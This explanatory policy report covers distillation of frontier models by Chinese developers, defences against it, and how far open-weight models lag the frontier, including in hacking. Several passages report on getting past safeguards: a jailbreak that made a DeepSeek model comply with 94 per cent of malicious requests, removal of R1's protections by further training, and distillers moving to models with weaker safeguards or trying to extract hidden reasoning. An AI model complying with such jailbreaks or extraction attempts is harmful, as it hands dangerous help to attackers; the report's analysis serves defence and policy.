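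Chips that China could buy legally in 2023 would still have been enough for the final training run of V4, a model eight months behind the frontier in 2026. V4 has 49 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens, which works out at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At the speed DeepSeek's chips achieved on V3, the 10,000 H800s in Patel and colleagues' estimate could do that much work in about a month. DeepSeek may have used newer chips, and the experiments would have needed many more chip-hours. Export controls don't remove chips already sold, and better methods keep making those chips more useful.

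DeepSeek has since lost its lead among open-weight developers. In July 2026 CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had probably been the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, about a fifth of the revenue that makes a frontier developer "large" in California. In September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which has no more than 16 billion active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its base model performs as well overall as V4 Pro's, though it scores 45.2 to V4 Pro's 51.5 on a test of long documents. According to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026), DeepSeek said that V4.1-Flash also beat Z.ai's and Moonshot's models on several benchmarks, and some American models on a few. But DeepSeek was still well behind Moonshot on Artificial Analysis's harder index the following month.

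Some company has always been close behind the frontier developers, but which company is closest has changed at least twice in two years. If a government had responded to R1 by watching DeepSeek closely, by the summer of 2026 it would have been watching a company that was no longer the closest.

### Origin, reach and delay after R1

R1 did not disprove the origin claim, because OpenAI had demonstrated this kind of reasoning first. Officials supervising OpenAI in September 2024 could have studied it before anyone else had a model that could do it. DeepSeek was the first to reach that level at such a low price and to publish a full recipe, but it did not produce a new level of capability, and CAISI's tests give no sign that it has done so since.

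R1's release most weakened the claim about reach. California's and the EU's rules for frontier models were not yet in force in January 2025, but R1's training compute was only a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger of $1 billion a year in research spending would probably have missed DeepSeek too. The European Commission could have designated R1 individually, but only after its release. DeepSeek's later model V4 Pro may well have crossed the EU's threshold, since its pretraining alone came within 3 per cent of it and the EU also counts later training stages. DeepSeek's models would take much longer to reach California's threshold, and California has little power over a company in Hangzhou in any case.

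R1 also weakened the delay claim by showing that a new ability could go from a closed American model to a free download in about four months. Users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by September 2025, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. R1 did not come with OpenAI's safeguards. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that users can trick it into giving dangerous advice, such as plans for making explosives, and that further training can remove its protections. They rate its safety as moderate on its own and much better with a separate filtering system, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out. When NIST used a common trick for getting round safeguards, the most secure DeepSeek model it tested, an update of R1, complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American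 models.

A model's willingness to help with an attack matters less if the model isn't very good at it. CAISI found DeepSeek furthest behind in some of the skills an attacker would want, especially hacking, so four months underestimates the delay for that hazard. The delay may also depend on what followers choose to publish. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that in December 2026 DeepSeek set conditions for releasing its future models, including restrictions on opening their weights. Those conditions don't bind Moonshot or Z.ai, which had both caught up with or overtaken DeepSeek by the time it adopted them.

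## How much of a model can rivals copy by training on its outputs?

Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models. It made them by distillation, training open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. The best of the six beat OpenAI's o1-mini at competition mathematics. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but a company can do much the same with a rival's model if it can collect enough of its outputs.

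### From query to copy

A distiller starts with a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and saves the replies. It then filters out the bad ones, for instance by running the teacher's code or comparing an answer with a known solution, and trains a weaker model, the student, to predict the remaining replies one token at a time. Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a typical collection has around a million prompts, and that getting them is often the hardest part.

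How much the student learns from each reply depends on what the distiller can see. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A developer distilling its own model can train the student on all of these probabilities. The student then adjusts its weights to reduce

L = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. Suppose the teacher has read "The capital of Australia is" and gives Canberra 90 per cent and Sydney 6 per cent. The student learns the right answer and also which wrong answer is the most tempting. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces this method to a 2015 paper on image classifiers by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who also flattened the probabilities so that the small ones counted for more.

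An outsider usually sees only the text. The sum then reduces to a single term, −ln q for the token the teacher produced, and the student learns nothing about Sydney from that reply. It could still learn the same probabilities, but it would need far more replies. Text can still be very informative if it includes the teacher's reasoning trace, the working that a reasoning model writes before it answers. OpenAI hides these traces by default, and Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Distillation researchers therefore test answers, reasoning and token probabilities separately, as in *ReAD* (2026).

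A distiller can also use the teacher to improve the student's own attempts. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student queried a stronger teacher during training and was then tested without it. The student succeeded on 47.5 per cent of tasks when it had only queried the teacher, 55.4 per cent when it had also been trained to imitate the responses it produced with that help, and 59.8 per cent when the researchers used those responses to score its own attempts. The two models exchanged only text, so hiding token probabilities doesn't prevent this kind of training.

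Distillation is not improper in itself. Developers routinely distil their own models to sell cheaper versions, and R1's licence lets anyone distil it. Distillation is unauthorised when the distiller breaks the teacher model's terms of access. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the Trump administration similarly distinguishes ordinary distillation from large, covert campaigns that use fraudulent accounts.

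### What the student learns

Early copies of ChatGPT were less capable than they seemed. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests the copies barely improved on the models they started from, except at tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. The researchers concluded that a developer would gain more from a better base model than from imitating ChatGPT.

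Base models have improved enormously since then, and a student can now imitate a teacher's reasoning as well as its tone. DeepSeek's R1 paper gives these scores, in per cent:

| Model | Training method | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 671 billion parameters | The teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
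| Llama, 70 billion | Distilled from R1 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Distilled from R1 | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | For comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The two 32-billion-parameter models started from the same base. The one trained on R1's outputs scored 25.6 points higher in mathematics than the one that learned to reason by trial and error, which is a large advantage for a developer that can train on a strong model's outputs. But none of the student models matched R1 on any of these tests, even though DeepSeek could use R1's full reasoning and filter it freely. The smallest student tripled GPT-4o's score in mathematics but fell well short of it in science, which suggests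 that a small model can absorb a method of reasoning more easily than a large body of knowledge.

The 2023 finding therefore holds for a weak student model trained only on polished answers, and much less for a strong one trained on the reasoning as well. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compares training on answers with training on reasoning. A raw Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved 0.76 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. Training on questions and answers alone raised this to 3.43 per cent, while training on reasoning from GPT, Claude or Gemini models raised it to between 52 and 55 per cent. On a harder set, the model solved 11 per cent of the problems after training on answers alone and 12 to 16 per cent after training on reasoning.

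The raw Llama model had probably learned most of the arithmetic needed for the easier problems during pretraining, and the traces taught it to write out its working. Meta's own conversational version of the same model solves more than three-quarters of these problems. The large jump in the score therefore probably doesn't reflect an equally large transfer of ability. If so, distillation would help most when a follower has already paid for a good base model.

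Some abilities transfer without any training. *D-Skill* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, 2026) uses a program that compares how a teacher model and a student model handle the same tasks, then writes lessons for the student to read as it works. The lessons closed 75 to 95 per cent of the gap between the two models on spreadsheet tasks, simulated household chores and chess puzzles. These are narrow tasks, and written lessons are unlikely to make a small model good at biology.

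It is harder to say how much distillation adds to a whole frontier-class model, and experts disagree. Lambert, who has written a textbook on this kind of training, thinks distillation mainly gives a model a start in a new field, and that the developer must still generate more data, filter it and carry out extensive reinforcement learning. As the amount of reinforcement learning grows, the teacher model accounts for less of the final performance. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, because its outputs can be hard to fit into another developer's training recipe.

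Anthropic thinks distillation matters more. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own experiments that copying general reasoning can help a student model acquire dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. It gives no figures for this result. If the finding is right, a developer can't keep a hazardous skill from spreading just by having its model refuse questions about it.

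### The campaigns of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) with Claude. Anthropic's September report described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
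|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | None | No count; bought other people's exchanges |

The companies reached Claude through resellers and networks of false accounts because Anthropic doesn't sell to Chinese companies. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, returned Claude's answers, and kept copies for training.

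Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other companies. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its public product plans, and Anthropic saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The evidence is detailed, but Anthropic hasn't published the records behind it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and cites the campaigns as a reason for stricter export controls.

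Even if every attribution is correct, the counts measure only how much the companies collected, not how much it improved their models. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up data it already had, and Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems. But Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are far more than the million or so examples Lambert describes, so it had plenty to choose from.

In September, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further. Their joint advisory (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies. Neither the advisory nor Anthropic's report measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out.

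The advisory also says that DeepSeek used a list of American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after the original V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but then the stated period is wrong. R1-Zero also counts against the "critical core" claim because it learned to reason without worked examples from anyone, though its base model's training data may still have included text from American models.

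### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports that within a week Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 and had used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. The Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions.

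Fable is unlikely to have contributed much to K3, because Moonshot could have used the public model for only about 18 days before it released K3. According to a notice Anthropic wrote for Claude, quoted in Willison (2026), the company released Fable 5 on 9 June, suspended access on 12 June because of export controls and restored it on 1 July. Lambert concludes that Fable "likely had no impact" on K3 as a teacher. Moonshot could easily have collected the data in that time, since Alibaba's campaign against Claude peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. But Moonshot must have finished pretraining K3 much earlier, so Fable's answers could have influenced only the last stages of its training.

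China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation as baseless. The ministry also cited the very short gap between the American and Chinese releases and said that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's, Axios reported.

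The security agencies repeated the allegation in September that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3, but they gave no quantity. Anthropic's report from the same month doesn't confirm this. It describes campaigns against Anthropic's Opus models and says that Moonshot sent the vast majority of its relayed requests to Opus. Z.ai is the only company it describes as targeting Fable.

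Anthropic has presented substantial evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's outputs for training, but nobody has published evidence that it used Fable's outputs to train K3. In his April 2026 memo, Kratsios had been more cautious about what distillation achieves, writing that the resulting products appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks", as the security association ASIS reported.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* finds indirect support for the allegation in K3's comparatively weak scores on hacking tests. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about hacking, so a model trained on Claude's outputs would see few examples. This explanation is plausible, but a model whose developer had done less training on hacking would get the same scores. The explanation is also in tension with Anthropic's finding that general reasoning carries over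 into dangerous fields.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislators tried to regulate copies directly. The RAISE bill they passed in June 2025 counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from another frontier model and spent more than $5 million on compute for it. Later amendments aligned the Act with California's law, which has no such clause, so they probably removed New York's clause along with the old definitions.

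The clause would have covered few copies anyway. The bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. The copied model also had to be a frontier model in the legal sense, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with less. Officials would also have had to prove where a developer's training data came from, which, judging by the argument over K3, is difficult even for a government with intelligence agencies.

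### Guarding the teacher

Distillation copies a capability into a model that the regulated developer doesn't control, without copying the safeguards. But the distiller still depends on that developer for new outputs. The developer can cut off this access, whereas it can't take back weights it has published.

Developers have focused on hiding their models' reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's experiments, says a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on a test of fixing software bugs, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), OpenAI also found that exact reasoning taught coding and defensive security better than summaries did. Distillation from summaries is still useful, though. The student trained on summaries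 of Claude's reasoning came close to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, which CAISI measured at 74 per cent on the same test.

Anthropic now shows customers summaries of Claude's reasoning, blocks attempts to extract the original and asks suspicious customers to prove who they are. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the new methods have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes similar defences. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

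The companies made these measurements themselves, and they can't count distillers they don't notice. Past defences have also stopped working as distillers adapted. When Anthropic banned one large group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another group. SenseTime bought conversations that other people had already had with Claude, which no check on SenseTime itself could have prevented.

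Z.ai's attempt to copy hacking skills suggests that safeguards can protect one model without stopping a rival from turning to others. Anthropic says that Z.ai gave up on Fable because the model's safeguards spoiled the data. Its staff then switched to an older Claude model and to the leading model of another American company, because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

Some Chinese companies can buy access to American models openly. OpenAI and Google confirmed in July that they sell AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of firms such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which American law allows, according to the Taiwanese news report *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (台灣產經新聞網, 2026). The sellers' terms may still forbid distillation, but a company that distills through a paid account in its own name is much harder to tell from an ordinary business customer than one that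 uses fake accounts.

The defences also cost money and annoy legitimate users. 许 reports that Anthropic has turned away distillers' paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them, since the reasoning is often the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. A company that guards its model carefully faces these drawbacks alone, while less careful competitors keep the revenue. This is a good argument for requiring every frontier developer to check its customers. The EU already requires developers to protect their model weights, but this doesn't prevent distillation, which needs only the model's outputs.

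Estimates of algorithmic progress give a rough idea of what such a duty could achieve. Ho and colleagues (2025), who leave out known distilled models, estimate that the compute needed to match a capability falls tenfold in about 16 months. Scher, who includes them, gives a median of 10 months. If distillation explained the whole difference, stopping it would give society about six more months to prepare before a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute caught up. The true gain is probably smaller, because the two estimates differ in other ways and no defence will stop every distiller.

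It will also shrink as open-weight models improve. Lambert suspects that these may be easier to learn from, since a distiller can run and modify them freely. Their full reasoning and token probabilities are also available, and nobody has to approve the customer. A company that wants to copy a model somewhat behind the frontier can use Kimi K3 as its teacher without sending any requests to Anthropic or OpenAI.

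## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trailed the best closed models at its release in July 2026 differ by about a factor of two. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts 95 days, while the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guesses about six months. The lag is the usual estimate of how long defenders have to prepare, so a regulator who relies on too high a figure could overestimate that time by months.

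### Counting the days

Researchers measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model and counting the days between the two releases. Raschka, who writes books about language models, used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, this index estimates general capability through item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates how difficult each question is and how able each candidate is. The index can put models from different years on one scale even if they didn't all take the same tests.

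Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, 64 days earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, by which time it was 93 days behind. Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December. Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached in June, 177 days before 3 December.

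Of these figures, only the 64 days is strictly a lag. The 93 days is the age of the best capability available to download, and it grows by a day every day until the next release. Ergo's 177 days shows how far American open-weight developers trail the leaders, but anyone who wanted a model as capable as Ergo could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro almost four weeks before Ergo came out.

By the same count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. But a lag can be measured only after an open-weight model catches up. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, and no open-weight model had matched it. A regulator planning for Fable 5.2's capabilities has to assume they will spread about as fast as earlier ones did.

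### Estimates from two months to ten

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The estimate used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It uses results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to these results and found that open-weight models reach a given task length 4.4 months after closed ones. Mozilla promotes open-source software, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

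The measured lag is longer on tests that developers can't study. A spring 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured how long after the first closed model an open-weight model passed each score threshold, with thresholds set five percentage points apart on most benchmarks. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose organisers keep at least some of the questions secret.

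Researchers also disagree about individual models. CAISI puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's main index and finds smaller gaps of only 2.2 months for V4 Pro and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2.

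| Date | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Spring 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Spring 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb's count for GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's main index | 3.4 months |
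| July 2026 | CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla's fit to METR's task lengths | 4.4 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka's count for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

### Why the estimates differ

Researchers call a test saturated when nearly all models pass it, because it no longer distinguishes between them. RedMonk (2026) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that both closed and open-weight models had effectively solved by about April 2024.

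The model behind CAISI's scores shows how saturation hides a gap. CAISI assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. On tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 per cent of the time. If V4 Pro's success rate is already 97 per cent, GPT-5.5's should be 99.8 per cent, a difference that would barely show on a benchmark of 30 problems. An index with many easy tests will therefore make trailing models look closer to the frontier than they are.

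Developers also train their models for the tests they know. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI found a lag of about eight months. GLM-5.2 solved 91 per cent of a public set of science questions, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 93 per cent. On CAISI's unpublished PortBench test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 80 per cent.

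Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, writes that the leading American developers pay enormous sums for new training environments, which are simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, and that followers buy them later at a steep discount. If a supplier can build an environment that resembles a test in a popular index, Chinese developers can keep up on that test. Lambert suspects that they focus on benchmarks slightly more than American developers do, because they want to appear close behind. He still thinks their models are strong, and calls it "incredibly naive" to attribute their success to training for tests.

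The private benchmarks may instead exaggerate the lag. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the questions, and a badly configured host lowers a model's score. Some developers of closed models have had partial access to supposedly private tests. Testers also try more closed models, so one of them is more likely to pass a threshold early by luck. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on its own servers. It checked the setup by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two tests. CAISI still put the model about six months behind, so poor hosting can't explain the whole difference.

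The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when two models are level. To allow for measurement error, Epoch AI recalculates its index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of those samples. This rule is generous because it includes models that only might have caught up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, with a confidence interval of 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag for early 2026 rose from four months to six.

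Whether there was a gap at all can depend on the index. Epoch AI's index put Llama 3.1 405B level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of summer 2024, so it showed no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. On the index that yaroslavvb used, the gap was widest that same year, when DeepSeek-V3 came out 9.8 months behind. That index applies recent, difficult tests to old models, and most models from 2023 score so low on them that their ranking is unreliable.

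All of these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's public release, so they exclude any time its developer used it privately before then. The preparation window may therefore be longer than the estimated lag.

### The same lag can hide a wider gap

A lag in months doesn't show how much better the leading models are. If the frontier rises by r points a month and followers trail it by L months, the gap in ability is

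gap = r × L

In early 2026, open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index and by an average of four months, which implies that the frontier was rising about 2 points a month. If the frontier rose 4 points a month instead and open-weight models stayed four months behind, the gap would double to 16 points.

Because the length of task that models can complete grows exponentially, a constant lag in months means a constant ratio between the task lengths that closed and open-weight models can handle. If task length doubles every d months and open-weight models lag by L months, closed models can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, which gives a ratio of 1.74. At that ratio, when the best closed model can complete one-hour tasks, the best open-weight model can complete tasks of about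 35 minutes, a difference of 25 minutes. When the closed model reaches 12 hours, the open-weight model reaches about seven, and the difference has grown to about five hours.

Raschka's scores suggest that the frontier has been speeding up. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 14 points above Ergo, and closed models first reached those two levels 84 days apart. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose level a closed model first reached 93 days before 3 December. Frontier scores therefore rose about twice as much in three months of autumn as in three months of summer. Two intervals are weak evidence of a trend, because scores jump whenever a developer releases a model. In July, thezvi already suspected that progress was speeding up, writing that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models had been, "but the months are denser now".

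Not every measure shows a growing gap in ability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the distance between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations over its sample. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) puts the best open-weight models six points behind GPT-5.5 on the company's main index in late April 2026. The gap fell to three points by the autumn, then rose to 12 in October when the index switched to harder tests. Some of the apparent catching up therefore came from the earlier tests having become too easy.

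The lag in months measures how long defenders have before an attacker can download a capability. The gap in ability measures how much better defenders' tools could be once that happens, provided the leading developers let them use the latest closed models.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

In June 2026, Dborin, the founder of an AI company, plotted the lag between open-weight and frontier models on Artificial Analysis's main index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. Dborin (2026) found that the lag had been shrinking since about summer 2024, and that a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026.

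By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier on that day. Raschka used a different index, but the main index had also shown a wide gap in October.

Dborin made the prediction half in jest and then gave good reasons to doubt it. Repeating the calculation on all 18 benchmarks and indexes that Artificial Analysis provided gave an average lag of just under five months, with almost no trend. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other tests it had grown moderately. The lag on the main index had followed the lag in coding, the skill in which open-weight models had improved most.

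A straight-line projection was also a poor choice. If the line had held after 3 December, open-weight models would have been ahead of closed ones by Christmas. Followers save time by copying methods that others have shown to work, and this advantage disappears as they approach the leader.

Extrapolating from Mozilla's figures would be the same mistake. They show task lengths doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. Mozilla doesn't make this forecast, and its report notes that the gap "resets every release cycle".

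The other evidence shows little sign of a lasting trend. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four, but the new figure is well within the earlier estimate's confidence interval. In the spring comparison, the lag on both public and private benchmarks was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. According to The Decoder, CAISI's report on V4 Pro showed the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while independent measurements showed it roughly constant. Two months later, CAISI put GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier than V4 Pro had been. Four to eight months is a reasonable planning range for general capability, with the lower end for skills that public benchmarks cover well, such as routine coding, and the upper end for unfamiliar work.

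### Judging models by the work they can do

R1 and Kimi K3 were a similar number of days behind the frontier when they were released, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think K3 matters far more. They write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. R1 was downloaded millions of times, so "nobody" is an exaggeration. Still, open models can become useful enough to replace closed ones without getting any closer to the frontier.

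Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also object to following one set of benchmarks over many years. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. At the start of each era, a leading laboratory makes an advance, and other developers then work out what it did and catch up. They tested models from each era on benchmarks from the same era, running open-weight models with the software and hardware in use when those models were released. In each new era, open-weight models took half as long as in the previous one to match that era's first closed model.

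That is weaker evidence of a shrinking lag than it sounds, because three eras give only two comparisons, and the researchers chose the benchmarks partly by personal taste. They also measure how long followers take to match the model that opened an era, while the leaders keep improving. In the first era, they compare Meta's Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, although GPT-4 had been out for four months when Llama 2 appeared. Followers could therefore reach each new kind of ability sooner and still be just as far behind the best model.

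Usage figures support the claim that open-weight models have become useful. Mozilla reports that August 2026 was the first month in which an open-weight model received the most requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text that month were open-weight. But OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and low prices also attract customers.

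K3 also comes closer to the leading closed models on some tasks than on others. On a test of computer tasks carried out through typed commands, it scored 88.3, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On professional knowledge work it was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, which under the usual Elo formula means a judge would prefer Fable's work about 63 per cent of the time. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle most in fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where training data is harder to get than computer code.

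A regulator has reason to judge models in a similar way, because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack. Followers may reach that point sooner for some hazards than for others. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag for hacking skills in general than Epoch AI's four-month average for general capability.

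## Do dangerous capabilities spread as fast as general ones?

In hacking, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, about the same lag as in general capability. Hacking ability is easier to measure than most dangerous capabilities, because a program can check whether an attack on a simulated target worked. Nobody can safely run an equivalent test for biological weapons, and the evidence on how fast that capability spreads is much weaker.

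### Seventy tasks and a simulated company

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models on two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight called for ten years or more in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

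The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

AISI concluded that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The 4-to-7-month range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the frontier even when it came out. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this test.

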